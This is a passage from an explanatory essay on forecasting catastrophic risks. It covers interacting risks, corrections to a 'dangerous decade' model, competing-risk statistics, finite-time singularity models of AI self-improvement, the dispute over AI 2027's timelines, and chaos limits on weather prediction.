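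Rob Wiblin, one of the interviewers, suspects that people like stories in which several things go wrong because extra details make a story more vivid, even though they make it less likely. Ord thinks that could be right but is wary of winning arguments by diagnosing the other side's biases. He says he would welcome a frightening example that worked numerically. He also says that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk take these indirect effects more seriously than he does.

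His argument is strong when applied to pairs of rare, unrelated disasters. As he concedes, it is weaker when the disasters are correlated, as they would be if the same technology drove them. It also applies less to the AI race, because international tension is common and would amplify one of the largest risks. The most important interactions may therefore involve a common condition that makes a large risk somewhat larger, rather than a second catastrophe.

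*A critique of The Precipice*, by four participants in a "red team" exercise, finds Ord's mathematics of combined risks very solid but questions the probabilities he puts into it. The probabilities rest largely on expert judgement about unprecedented events, and experts get almost no feedback on such judgements. The critics disagreed about whether unreliable numbers are better than none. Their doubts apply even more to couplings, because an analyst must estimate the AI risk twice, once with a war and once without.

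### The "dangerous decade"

Shovelain and Turchin try to say when the danger arrives. Their 2018 draft starts with *n* groups that each have a probability *p* of causing a global catastrophe in any year. Over *T* years, the chance of a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*)

If each of 100 groups has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 10 per cent after about a century and 95 per cent after about 3,000 years. If the number of groups instead grows exponentially as equipment gets cheaper, the chance in the model climbs from negligible to overwhelming within a "dangerous decade", which could begin as early as the 2020s.

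The formula they plot for this case, where *x* is the number of years, is

1 − 0.99999^(*x*e^(0.5*x*))

The formula's exponent is wrong. It should be the total number of agent-years, one for each year that each actor has had access to the technology. Shovelain and Turchin instead multiply the number of actors in the latest year by the number of years so far, as if today's actors had always existed.

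The hazard in year *t* should be 0.00001 × e^(0.5*t*), and the chance of catastrophe by year *x* follows from integrating it:

1 − exp(−0.00001 × (e^(0.5*x*) − 1)/0.5)

At year 20 their formula gives about 99 per cent, while the integral gives about 36 per cent. The draft also has a version that multiplies the survival probabilities for each year, which is the right approach. In a note beside it, someone asks why the product sign is necessary and why one can't just substitute the growing number of actors into the original equation.

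The growth rate also has a smaller error. The number of actors is described as doubling every two years, but a quantity that grows as e^(0.5*x*) doubles every 1.4 years. A two-year doubling needs a rate of about 0.35. The error matters more than a tenfold disagreement about *p* would. The corrected model gives the following dates.

| Starting hazard per year | Growth rate | Doubling time | Year when risk reaches 10% | Median year | Year when risk reaches 90% |
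|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 years | 17.1 | 20.9 | 23.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 years | 12.5 | 16.3 | 18.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.35 | 2.0 years | 23.7 | 29.1 | 32.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | 2.8 years | 31.5 | 39.0 | 43.8 |

There is still a dangerous decade after the correction. At the original growth rate, the chance of catastrophe rises from 10 to 90 per cent in about six years, but later than Shovelain and Turchin thought. They were also right that the starting conditions matter surprisingly little. A tenfold change in the initial hazard moves the median by 4.6 years, because that is how long the hazard takes to grow tenfold at that rate.

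By contrast, halving the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the median from about year 21 to year 39. Shovelain and Turchin suggest that wealth is so unequally distributed that halving the price of a piece of equipment might triple the number of people who can afford it. They note that this leaves the curve's general shape unchanged. But it multiplies the growth rate by about 1.6, which would bring the median forward from year 21 to year 14.

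They also try letting each actor become more dangerous over time, which makes catastrophe almost inevitable within a single doubling. But in the equation they plot, the probability that one actor causes a catastrophe passes 100 per cent just before year three, which is impossible. They ask in the draft whether to cap it. The sudden jump is not evidence that real technologies behave this way.

Even the corrected dates assume that *p* is constant, but newcomers may differ from the people who had the technology first. Ord tells 80,000 Hours that if a hundred times as many people gain a dangerous ability, we can learn very little about what will happen from the record of the few who had it before. Wiblin adds that early users may have gone through years of training that filtered out unstable people. If so, *p* would rise as access spreads, though licensing or better defences could lower it.

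Shovelain and Turchin's draft does not support the claim that interaction makes timing unpredictable. They state that they left out interactions between risks. Their model is also insensitive to initial conditions, which would make the date easier to predict if the growth rate were known. But researchers would have to know that rate decades ahead.

To add coupling to the model, suppose that access to dangerous biology grows at a rate of 0.25 until AI speeds up research, and at 0.5 from then on. The median date of a catastrophe is about year 26 if the speed-up comes in year 10, and about year 31 if it comes in year 20. Ten years of uncertainty about the date of the speed-up therefore become about five years of uncertainty about the date of the catastrophe. If AI quadrupled the growth rate instead of doubling it, roughly three-quarters of the uncertainty would carry over. A one-way link of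 this kind always passes on only part of the uncertainty. To magnify the uncertainty, a model needs something else, such as feedback from biology to AI or a growth equation that reaches infinity.

### Cascades to 2075

In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim and Ahmad (2024) account for interactions between risks. They ask how many large disasters, close together, it would take to set humanity on a path towards extinction. They projected 19 indicators, including GDP, trade and the cost of genome sequencing, to 2075, using 10 to 50 years of data for each. They then grouped the indicators into indices for science and technology, social dynamics, ecology, health, the economy and governance.

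Undheim and Ahmad take their shocks from five scenarios: a boom that ends in collapse, a climate cataclysm, runaway AI, an escaped synthetic organism and a third world war. In the individual scenarios, a disaster mostly slows growth, by as much as half if it is severe. They base the shape of the slump on the Great Depression, with effects lasting about a decade and the worst in the first five to seven years. They then combine scenarios, such as runaway AI with the escaped organism or with the climate cataclysm. In a final "monster" scenario, everything goes wrong and the decline is 1.1 to 1.3 times as steep.

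The world mostly recovers within 25 years of a single disaster, but if several strike in quick succession around 2050, it does not recover by 2075. Undheim and Ahmad conclude that humanity should do whatever it takes to avoid large cascades.

Most of this result follows from the assumptions. The combined scenarios assume negative growth and very little rebound before 2075, so the failure to recover by 2075 is nearly built in. As an illustration, an economy whose growth slows from 2 to 1 per cent a year is 28 per cent larger after 25 years, while one that shrinks by 2 per cent a year is 40 per cent smaller. Multiplying that rate of decline by 1.3 makes the economy 48 per cent smaller, so the interaction multiplier adds much less to the loss than the switch from slow growth to contraction.

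Undheim and Ahmad's answer to their main question also varies. In the abstract, they say that three to five catastrophes lead towards extinction if there is a modest interaction effect. In the discussion, they report that severe effects took five to seven catastrophes if two catastrophes only doubled the damage, and far fewer if the effects compounded. In the conclusion, they put the number at two or more. Some of the difference comes from different assumptions about how strongly catastrophes interact, which nobody has measured.

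Economic output is a poor guide to extinction. In the written story, the escaped organism eventually ruins drinking water, yet GDP stays at or above its normal path in the projection for that disaster alone, because Undheim and Ahmad expect profits from synthetic biology to offset the losses. They did not model deaths or assign probabilities to the disasters, and they acknowledge that even the monster scenario stops short of extinction. The study illustrates how shocks that arrive before recovery could be worse than the same shocks spread out, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is or how strong the interactions are.

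### What the first catastrophe hides

The strength of these interactions is hard to estimate from data because existential risks are an extreme case of what statisticians call competing risks. If a patient dies of a heart attack, we never learn when cancer would have killed her. Likewise, if an engineered pandemic causes extinction in 2060, nobody will find out when AI would have caused it.

The presence of one risk changes the observed timing of another. Suppose AI and pandemics each have a constant hazard rate of 1 per cent a year. Either one alone would cause a catastrophe after 100 years on average. With both present, the first catastrophe comes after 50 years on average, and so does an AI catastrophe in the futures where it comes first. This average is earlier even though AI's hazard rate is unchanged, because a pandemic often comes first in the futures where an AI catastrophe would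 have come late.

The statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (1975) that we cannot tell whether risks are independent if the data record only which event came first and when. For any set of dependent risks, there is a set of independent ones that would produce the same data.

From the records, an analyst can calculate the rate at which each kind of event strikes at each age, among those not yet struck by anything. By the formula for adding hazards, independent risks with exactly those rates would produce the same distribution of first events and their timing. An analyst therefore can't tell from such data, even an unlimited amount, whether the risks are coupled.

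The two explanations can still imply different policies. In a hypothetical large population of civilisations, half are careful and face no risk, and half are careless and face hazards of 2 per cent a year from AI and 2 per cent a year from pandemics. Within 50 years, 43 per cent of all the civilisations have perished. The observed hazard of each kind starts at 1 per cent a year and falls to about 0.24 per cent as the careless ones die off. A historian who didn't know about the carelessness could fully explain these figures with two independent risks that both decline over time.

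Suppose somebody eliminates the AI risk everywhere. The historian would expect pandemics to destroy 25 per cent of civilisations within 50 years. The true figure is 32 per cent, because many of the civilisations saved from AI are careless ones that a pandemic later destroys. The historian would therefore overestimate the benefit of eliminating the AI risk, even with complete records.

Humanity has only one civilisation to observe and no existential catastrophes on record, so researchers have to study how the risks work, or smaller events that leave survivors. After a limited war, for example, they could check whether governments had dropped safety rules for AI and whether accidents had become more common.

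## Models of self-accelerating growth: why the date of a singularity is so sensitive

In the model above, where AI sped up dangerous biology, ten years of uncertainty about the timing of the speed-up led to only about five years of uncertainty about the timing of the catastrophe. Feedback can also magnify uncertainty. Some models of an intelligence explosion use growth equations that reach a mathematical singularity at a definite date, known as a finite-time singularity. In these models, a small error in estimating the strength of the feedback can move the predicted date by decades or remove it altogether.

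### A growth equation with a date in it

Let *x* be the quantity that grows, such as the capability of AI systems, and suppose that

d*x*/d*t* = *a* *x*^(1+*e*)

The constant *a* scales the growth rate, and *e* (here a small number, not the base of natural logarithms) sets the strength of the feedback. At *e* = 0, *x* grows exponentially. As *x* increases, its percentage growth rate rises if *e* is positive and falls if *e* is negative.

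Collecting *x* on one side and integrating from the starting size *x*₀ gives

(*x*₀^(−*e*) − *x*^(−*e*)) / *e* = *a* *t*

If *e* is positive, *x*^(−*e*) shrinks towards zero as *x* grows, so *x* becomes infinite at

*t*\* = 1 / (*a* *e* *x*₀^*e*)

The table shows what happens if *a* is 0.5 a year and *x* starts at 1.

| *e* | Size after 2 years | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 1 million | Years to infinity |
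|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.05 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2.87 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 2.79 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 40 |
| 0 | 2.72 | 13.8 | 27.6 | never |
| −0.05 | 2.65 | 16.5 | 39.8 | never |

After two years, the largest of the five sizes is only 15 per cent larger than the smallest. An analyst whose measure of AI capability was off by that much would struggle to tell a singularity in ten years from no singularity.

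The mean and median dates are also unreliable. Suppose the analyst thinks *e* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The median date is then 20 years away, but there is a one in ten chance that the singularity is more than 100 years away, and the mean is infinite because very small values of *e* give such remote dates. If there is also a one in three chance that *e* is zero or negative, the median moves from 20 years to 40. Once that chance reaches one in two, there is no finite median date either. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that a mean or median prediction may be of little use to decision-makers when growth is exponential or faster.

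But AI doesn't have to become infinitely capable to be dangerous. If the danger begins when *x* reaches 1,000, it is between 7.5 and 16.5 years away in the five rows of the table, a wide but usable range. Much of the sensitivity comes from trying to predict when *x* becomes infinite, and predictions for lower thresholds are less sensitive.

The starting state hardly affects the date of the singularity. With *e* at 0.1, doubling *x*₀ brings the singularity forward from 20 years away to 18.7, so someone who knew *a* and *e* exactly could predict the date fairly well from a rough measurement of the current state. This differs from chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The date is hard to predict because *e* may be close to zero, where a small error in *e* makes a large difference to the date.

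### Faster than exponential, but with no date

In the equation above, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this follows from the choice of a power of *x* and is not true in general. If d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*), where *f* is positive throughout, the time to reach infinity is

*t*\* = ∫ d*x*/*f*(*x*), from *x*₀ to infinity

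There is a date only if this integral is finite. Take

d*x*/d*t* = *x* ln *x*

and start *x* anywhere above 1. The growth rate is ln *x*, which rises without limit, so *x* eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(*x* ln *x*) is ln(ln *x*), which also rises without limit, so *x* never reaches infinity. Dividing the equation by *x* shows that ln *x* grows exponentially. If time is in years, the logarithm of *x* doubles about every eight months, and it can go on doubling for ever.

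Ord thinks such growth could occur if *x* is the number of AI researchers and they benefit a little from each other's work, so that each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of that number. Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, also preferred this equation. He found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Only a narrow range of equations behaves this way. Replacing ln *x* with (ln *x*)^1.01 is enough to restore a finite date for the singularity, and mildly diminishing returns would slow the growth to exponential or less. Ord would consider this case a minor point if AI could improve itself continuously.

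### How long each generation takes

In practice, people or machines have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help build the next one. The time that one trip round this loop takes is the generation time. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time before it. The total time for infinitely many generations is

12 / (1 − *r*) months

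If each generation takes half as long as the last, the series ends at 24 months. If each takes 10 per cent less time than the last, it ends at 120 months, and if each takes 5 per cent less, at 240. So an analyst who assumes 10 per cent when the true figure is 5 per cent predicts the singularity ten years too early.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a version of self-accelerating growth in 1985. If AIs did the research that doubles the speed of computers, each doubling would also double the speed of the AIs. If the first doubling took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would occur within four years.

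For a singularity to happen, generation times must approach zero fast enough. If the generations took 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the generation's number), the thousandth would end after about seven and a half years and the millionth after about 14, but the total time would still grow without limit. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements to an infinite one. The size of each improvement matters little. Adding one unit per generation is enough if the generations shorten quickly. Even squaring capability every generation never produces a singularity if each generation takes at least a day.

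Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI system could rewrite the software around it in seconds, but would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same. He therefore expects an intelligence explosion to speed up until it reaches the minimum generation time, continue for a while as a faster exponential, and finally level off.

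A minimum generation length removes the mathematical singularity but may do little for safety. Suppose each generation doubles capability, and generations halve in length from 12 months until they reach a minimum of one month. Capability reaches 16 times its original level after 22.5 months, and about 65,000 times its original level a year after that.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* also includes a delay between an improvement and the better research it leads to. In the model, this delay, the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of further progress determine whether the loop is stable and how quickly its effects appear. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. This would show how fast the loop was running, but not whether a singularity lay ahead, because that depends on the whole future course of growth, and the feedback could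 later strengthen or weaken.

### The population "doomsday" of 2026

Researchers had already used these equations to predict dates long before there was any AI to speak of. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They fitted a curve to estimates of world population going back about two thousand years and found that

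population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gives a formula in which the population becomes infinite when the term in brackets, the time left until the predicted date, reaches zero. The paper puts the uncertainty in that date at about five and a half years either way, so the exact day was partly a joke. It was also the birthday of the lead author, Heinz von Foerster.

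The exponent is so close to 1 that the percentage growth rate is nearly proportional to the population, which makes *e* about 1. A sensible mechanism for this is that more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer found a similar pattern over the past million years.

For decades the formula was reasonably accurate. It gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4.1 billion, and 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. But it gives 205 billion for the start of 2026, and in October 2026, weeks before the predicted date, the world has about 8.3 billion.

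The fit failed because the feedback changed. Population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent, mainly because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated and gained access to contraception. The growth rate fell while the population rose, which means *e* had become negative. This change was visible in the growth rate some 30 years before the total fell clearly below the formula. The growth rate is therefore a better check on a curve like this than the total, which can stay close to the formula long after the mechanism has gone.

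In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001), Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette used economic and financial data as well as population data to put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had already peaked, and took this as a sign that the world was starting to shift to a new regime. Their date therefore marks a change in how the world grows, and it is hard to test because the new regime could take many forms.

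They also showed that population can accelerate towards a singularity when it interacts with capital and technology, even if it would not do so alone. A simple example is

d*x*/d*t* = *a* *x* *y* and d*y*/d*t* = *a* *x* *y*

If *y* stays at 1, *x* grows exponentially and has no singularity, and the same is true of *y* if *x* stays at 1. If both start at 1 and grow together, each follows d*x*/d*t* = *a* *x*² and becomes infinite after 1/*a* years, or two years if *a* is 0.5. The interaction between the two kinds of growth creates a singularity date that neither has by itself, but two catastrophes need not interact in the same way.

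Andrey Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) analysed two lists of major milestones in the history of life and civilisation, which arrive at ever shorter intervals. The curves he fitted to the lists put the singularity at 2029 and 2027. He interpreted these dates as an inflection point, after which the pace of change would start to slow. This interpretation matches what happened to population much better than a literal explosion would.

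But lists of milestones are weak evidence for any date. People remember recent events in more detail, so a list might include one milestone from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million years ago, one from ten million, and so on. Milestones spaced this way produce the kind of curve Korotayev fitted, with a singularity close to the date the list was made. The acceleration may be real, but some of it could come from how people choose milestones.

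### Is AI research already feeding itself?

For AI, researchers can try to measure the feedback directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. The paper calls this "self-sustaining acceleration", which corresponds to a positive *e*. It allows for the feedback to weaken later, so the acceleration need not end in a singularity.

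Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

They take the return to research as 1, because both research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. They estimate the last factor at 6.5 from the relation between computing power and this score. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

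Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required research to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet but seems to be getting stronger.

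This conclusion depends on very uncertain numbers. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year. Using it in the first factor, with everything else unchanged, lowers the requirement from 15 to about 7 per cent a point, so 9 per cent would be enough. But they also think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives about 4 per cent a point, which is below both requirements. The available estimates therefore don't settle whether *e* is positive.

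Acceleration could also be temporary. The parts of AI training that AI cannot improve would eventually limit overall progress, as clinical trials and construction do in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", and think AI progress may accelerate on tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming, before messier ones. If so, the risk from cyberattacks could rise sharply while the risk from engineered pandemics rises more slowly.

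Revenue from better AI may also strengthen the loop. Cunningham and colleagues build on work by Tom Davidson and others to show that several loops can together cause self-sustaining acceleration even if none could alone. For example, if the loops' total contribution must exceed 1 and the research loop contributes 0.6, economic loops that contribute 0.5 are enough. The economic loops are slower because companies have to raise money and build data centres.

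### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI become superintelligent in 2027. A supporting model forecast when "superhuman coders" would arrive. One version extrapolated AI's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecasters gave about 40 per cent probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

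A computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that this curve always reaches infinity. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, it does so after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whether the starting horizon is 15 minutes or a nanosecond. The curve is the power equation again, with *e* at about 0.15. If each doubling took 15 per cent less time than the last, which is the figure in the caption of one of the project's own graphs, the curve would reach infinity after 30 months. The original model treated the 10 per cent as certain.

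To show how little could be concluded from METR's data, titotal fitted two different curves to its only 11 measurements. Both curves had three parameters and fitted almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

The forecasters had supported their curve partly by arguing that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, so later doublings might also be easier for AI. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

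Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. He agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model well. But he found titotal's alternative less plausible, and argued that nobody could yet test every important part of such a model against data. He also thought doublings would become easier mainly at long horizons, since going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. titotal answered that, with the model's median settings, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. That is too little time to add much computing power, data or staff, and AI's help with research was counted separately in the model.

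In a longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters admitted a few mistakes but denied that these made the model bad. On their website, they argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that combining the two is better than using vibes alone.

That argument justifies building a model, but it does little to justify giving 40 per cent weight to one curve with a parameter fixed at 10 per cent. Lifland has since updated the model to treat that parameter as uncertain, and the same update moved his dates later. titotal's alternative curve also has little theory behind it, so the two fits are better evidence of our ignorance than of slow progress.

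An infinite time horizon might also mean less than it seems. Ord compares the measure to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable, that time becomes infinite, but the only change is that its success rate has reached 100 per cent. An AI system with an infinite horizon on routine computer tasks could still learn slowly or lack creativity.

### The case against the singularity hypothesis

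The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such rapid growth will happen. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he examines the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. This would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, which he thinks the claim's defenders have not justified. David Chalmers, for example, assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, but Thorstad objects that this assumption is itself in doubt. He also points out that good ideas get harder to find, any step that AI can't speed up becomes a bottleneck, and hardware eventually runs into physical limits. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, the kind with a singularity, a strong assumption.

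There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the historical pace of progress in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But this doesn't show that *e* is negative for AI. Ord describes a standard economic model in which more efficient AI also supplies more researchers. In that model

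*e* = *λ* − *β*

where *λ* measures how much extra researchers add when they all work at the same time, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.6, *e* is 0.1 and there is a singularity. If *β* is 0.8, *e* is −0.1 and there isn't one. Thorstad needs *β* to be larger than *λ*, which is a much stronger claim than that ideas get harder to find.

He also argues that intelligence has grown more slowly than the computing power behind it, though much depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Ord notes that chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale can therefore determine whether growth is faster than exponential, but it usually doesn't affect whether growth reaches infinity, because if a number becomes infinite, so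 does its logarithm.

Thorstad is most convincing when he argues that the burden of proof falls on people who predict a singularity. Their prediction requires the feedback to stay strong through enormous growth, and the population forecast shows that a mechanism can stop after working for centuries. His argument is less convincing as reassurance about existential risk, because fast growth can be dangerous without accelerating for long. Ord points out that if AI made its own development ten times faster and the pace then stopped rising, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress in AI.

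## Chaos and tipping points: limits of prediction in systems that can be measured

A chaotic system is deterministic, so its present state fixes its future. Unlike the growth equations above, it is hard to forecast because tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. People who call world history chaotic usually have the weather in mind. The weather is a useful example because meteorologists have measured how fast their forecast errors grow and can check their forecasts daily.

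### How errors grow

*Chaos at fifty*, in Physics Today, recounts how Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, came across the problem while running a 12-variable weather model on his first computer. To repeat part of a run, he typed in numbers from a printout, which showed three decimal places although the machine stored six. The new run matched the old one at first, then diverged until the two had nothing in common.

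*Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) found the same instability in three equations that describe a layer of fluid heated from below. Lorenz also reduced it to a rule simple enough to work by hand. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and, if the number was above a half, subtracts the result from 2. Starting from 0.2, the sequence alternates between 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from 0.201, it looks much the same for several steps, but after nine steps it is at 0.912 while the original sequence is at 0.4, because the gap doubles at every step, from 0.001 to 0.512.

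If errors grow exponentially at a rate *L*, a forecast stays useful for a time

*T* = (1/*L*) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

When the tolerated error is as large as the system's ordinary variation, *T* is the predictability horizon, the time beyond which a forecast of the system's particular state is no better than using the system's long-run average as the prediction.

Because the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, large gains in accuracy extend it only modestly. If errors double every two days, *L* is about 0.35 a day, and measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the horizon by only about 20 days. A further thousandfold improvement adds another 20. In 1963 Lorenz could not say how long the horizon was for the real atmosphere, and thought it might be a few days or a few centuries. *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975)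 reported error-doubling times of two to four days in several large computer models.

### A horizon that better data cannot move

By this formula, a forecaster who measures accurately enough can predict as far ahead as she likes. In 1969 Lorenz argued that some systems can't be predicted beyond a certain time, however small the measurement errors. The atmosphere, for example, contains cyclones, clouds inside the cyclones and eddies inside the clouds. Errors in the smaller structures grow faster, then spread to the larger ones.

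The physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts well for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes removes some error, but the smaller scales that remain unresolved have errors that grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again. The total is

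7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

however small the boxes become. The arithmetic is the same as for AI generations that each take half as long as the last, except that here it puts a limit on foresight. Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the milder instability of the 1963 equations. He adds that nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion have this property.

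The limit may also matter less in practice than the argument implies. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and found that the largest errors were in the large-scale patterns from the start. Better observations could reduce such errors.

### Tests with machine-learning weather models

Machine-learning weather models allow a new test of the two-week limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, which forecasts the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. They ran it from the best available estimate of the weather on a past date and compared the forecast with what had happened. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted those numbers slightly and ran the model again. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020.

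Vonich and Hakim's adjusted starting states cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and all 732 forecasts improved by at least 77 per cent. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, whose starting states they adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some detectable skill lasted 33. They concluded that the atmosphere is probably predictable at large scales for about that long. No forecaster could have used these starting states at the time, because finding them required knowing the following month's weather.

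Vonich and Hakim's results already gave a reason for caution. When they gave the adjusted states to another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Part of the adjustment had evidently compensated for GraphCast's faults.

*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) followed this up by also testing changes to the model with the starting state left alone. Over ten days, changing only the starting state cut GraphCast's error by 79 per cent, changing only the model by 76 per cent, and changing both by 80 per cent. Because these reductions were so similar, Vonich and Hakim could not determine from the forecasts whether the original error lay in the measurements or in the model.

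Next, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With that check, the benefit to GraphCast from the new starting state alone dropped from 79 to 31 per cent, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14 to 21 per cent. They now doubt their reading of the 30-day result, because they can't tell how much of it reflects real predictive skill and how much comes from fitting the model to a known answer.

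Using these models to test Lorenz's argument has another problem. In a physics-based model, shrinking the initial error a thousandfold makes the remaining error grow very fast at first, as Lorenz expected. Palmer reports that Tobias Selz and George Craig found no such rapid growth in Pangu-Weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast events. The models learn the average effect of clouds and eddies on the large-scale weather but don't reproduce the fast-growing errors that clouds and eddies cause.

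Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the one-hour version continuously, small errors grew in a way much closer to how they grow in a physics-based model, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, down from 9.3. Ignoring detail can therefore improve a forecast of large-scale weather. But a model that leaves out the butterfly effect is poorly suited to testing whether that effect limits prediction of the real atmosphere. The two-week limit looks less certain than it did ten years ago, but no forecast made in advance has yet exceeded it by a wide margin.

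### Four ways for a forecast to fail

Chaos is only one reason for missing a date, and it is often not the main one. The remedy depends on which reason applies.

| Source of failure | Example | What better data can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Where a storm will be in three weeks | Extend the horizon by a fixed time for each tenfold improvement, perhaps up to a limit |
| Uncertain parameters | How strongly AI progress speeds up AI research | Cure it, as long as the parameter stays the same |
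| Random shocks | The day a worn machine part breaks | Improve the odds but usually not the date |
| People reacting to the forecast | A warning that leads governments to act | Help only if the forecaster can also predict the reaction |

Parameter uncertainty is the easiest of these limits on prediction to reduce. If measurement errors are independent, taking four times as many measurements halves the uncertainty. That may still be too slow when the date depends on whether a parameter is just above or just below zero, as in the growth equations. The parameter may also change, as it did for world population.

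Whether an event counts as a random shock depends partly on what the observer knows. Asteroid strikes were once unpredictable, but astronomers can now calculate the orbits of most large asteroids near the Earth decades ahead. Spontaneous equipment failures are harder to predict. An engineer with excellent records might know that 1 per cent of a certain part fail each year without knowing which ones will.

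A published forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Suppose the risk of a crisis is 60 per cent if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precaution to lower the risk by half a point. A published forecast of 40 per cent will be correct, because the precautions lower the risk to 40. But suppose instead that the government does nothing about forecasts below 50 per cent, leaving the risk at 80 per cent, and takes drastic action at 50 per cent or above, which cuts the risk to 10. Then no published forecast can be correct, even if the forecaster has perfect data, though she could still make a correct forecast if she kept it secret.

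A forecast of an early intelligence explosion might attract investment that makes it happen sooner, or regulation that delays it. Forecasters could not determine which by using more computing power.

### Warnings before a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small push produces a large change that is hard to reverse. The Amazon rainforest and the great ice sheets may have tipping points. Unlike a chaotic system, a system approaching a threshold may show warning signs.

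The reason is that it recovers more slowly from disturbances. Let *x* be its distance from its normal state, and suppose that

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* *x* + random shocks

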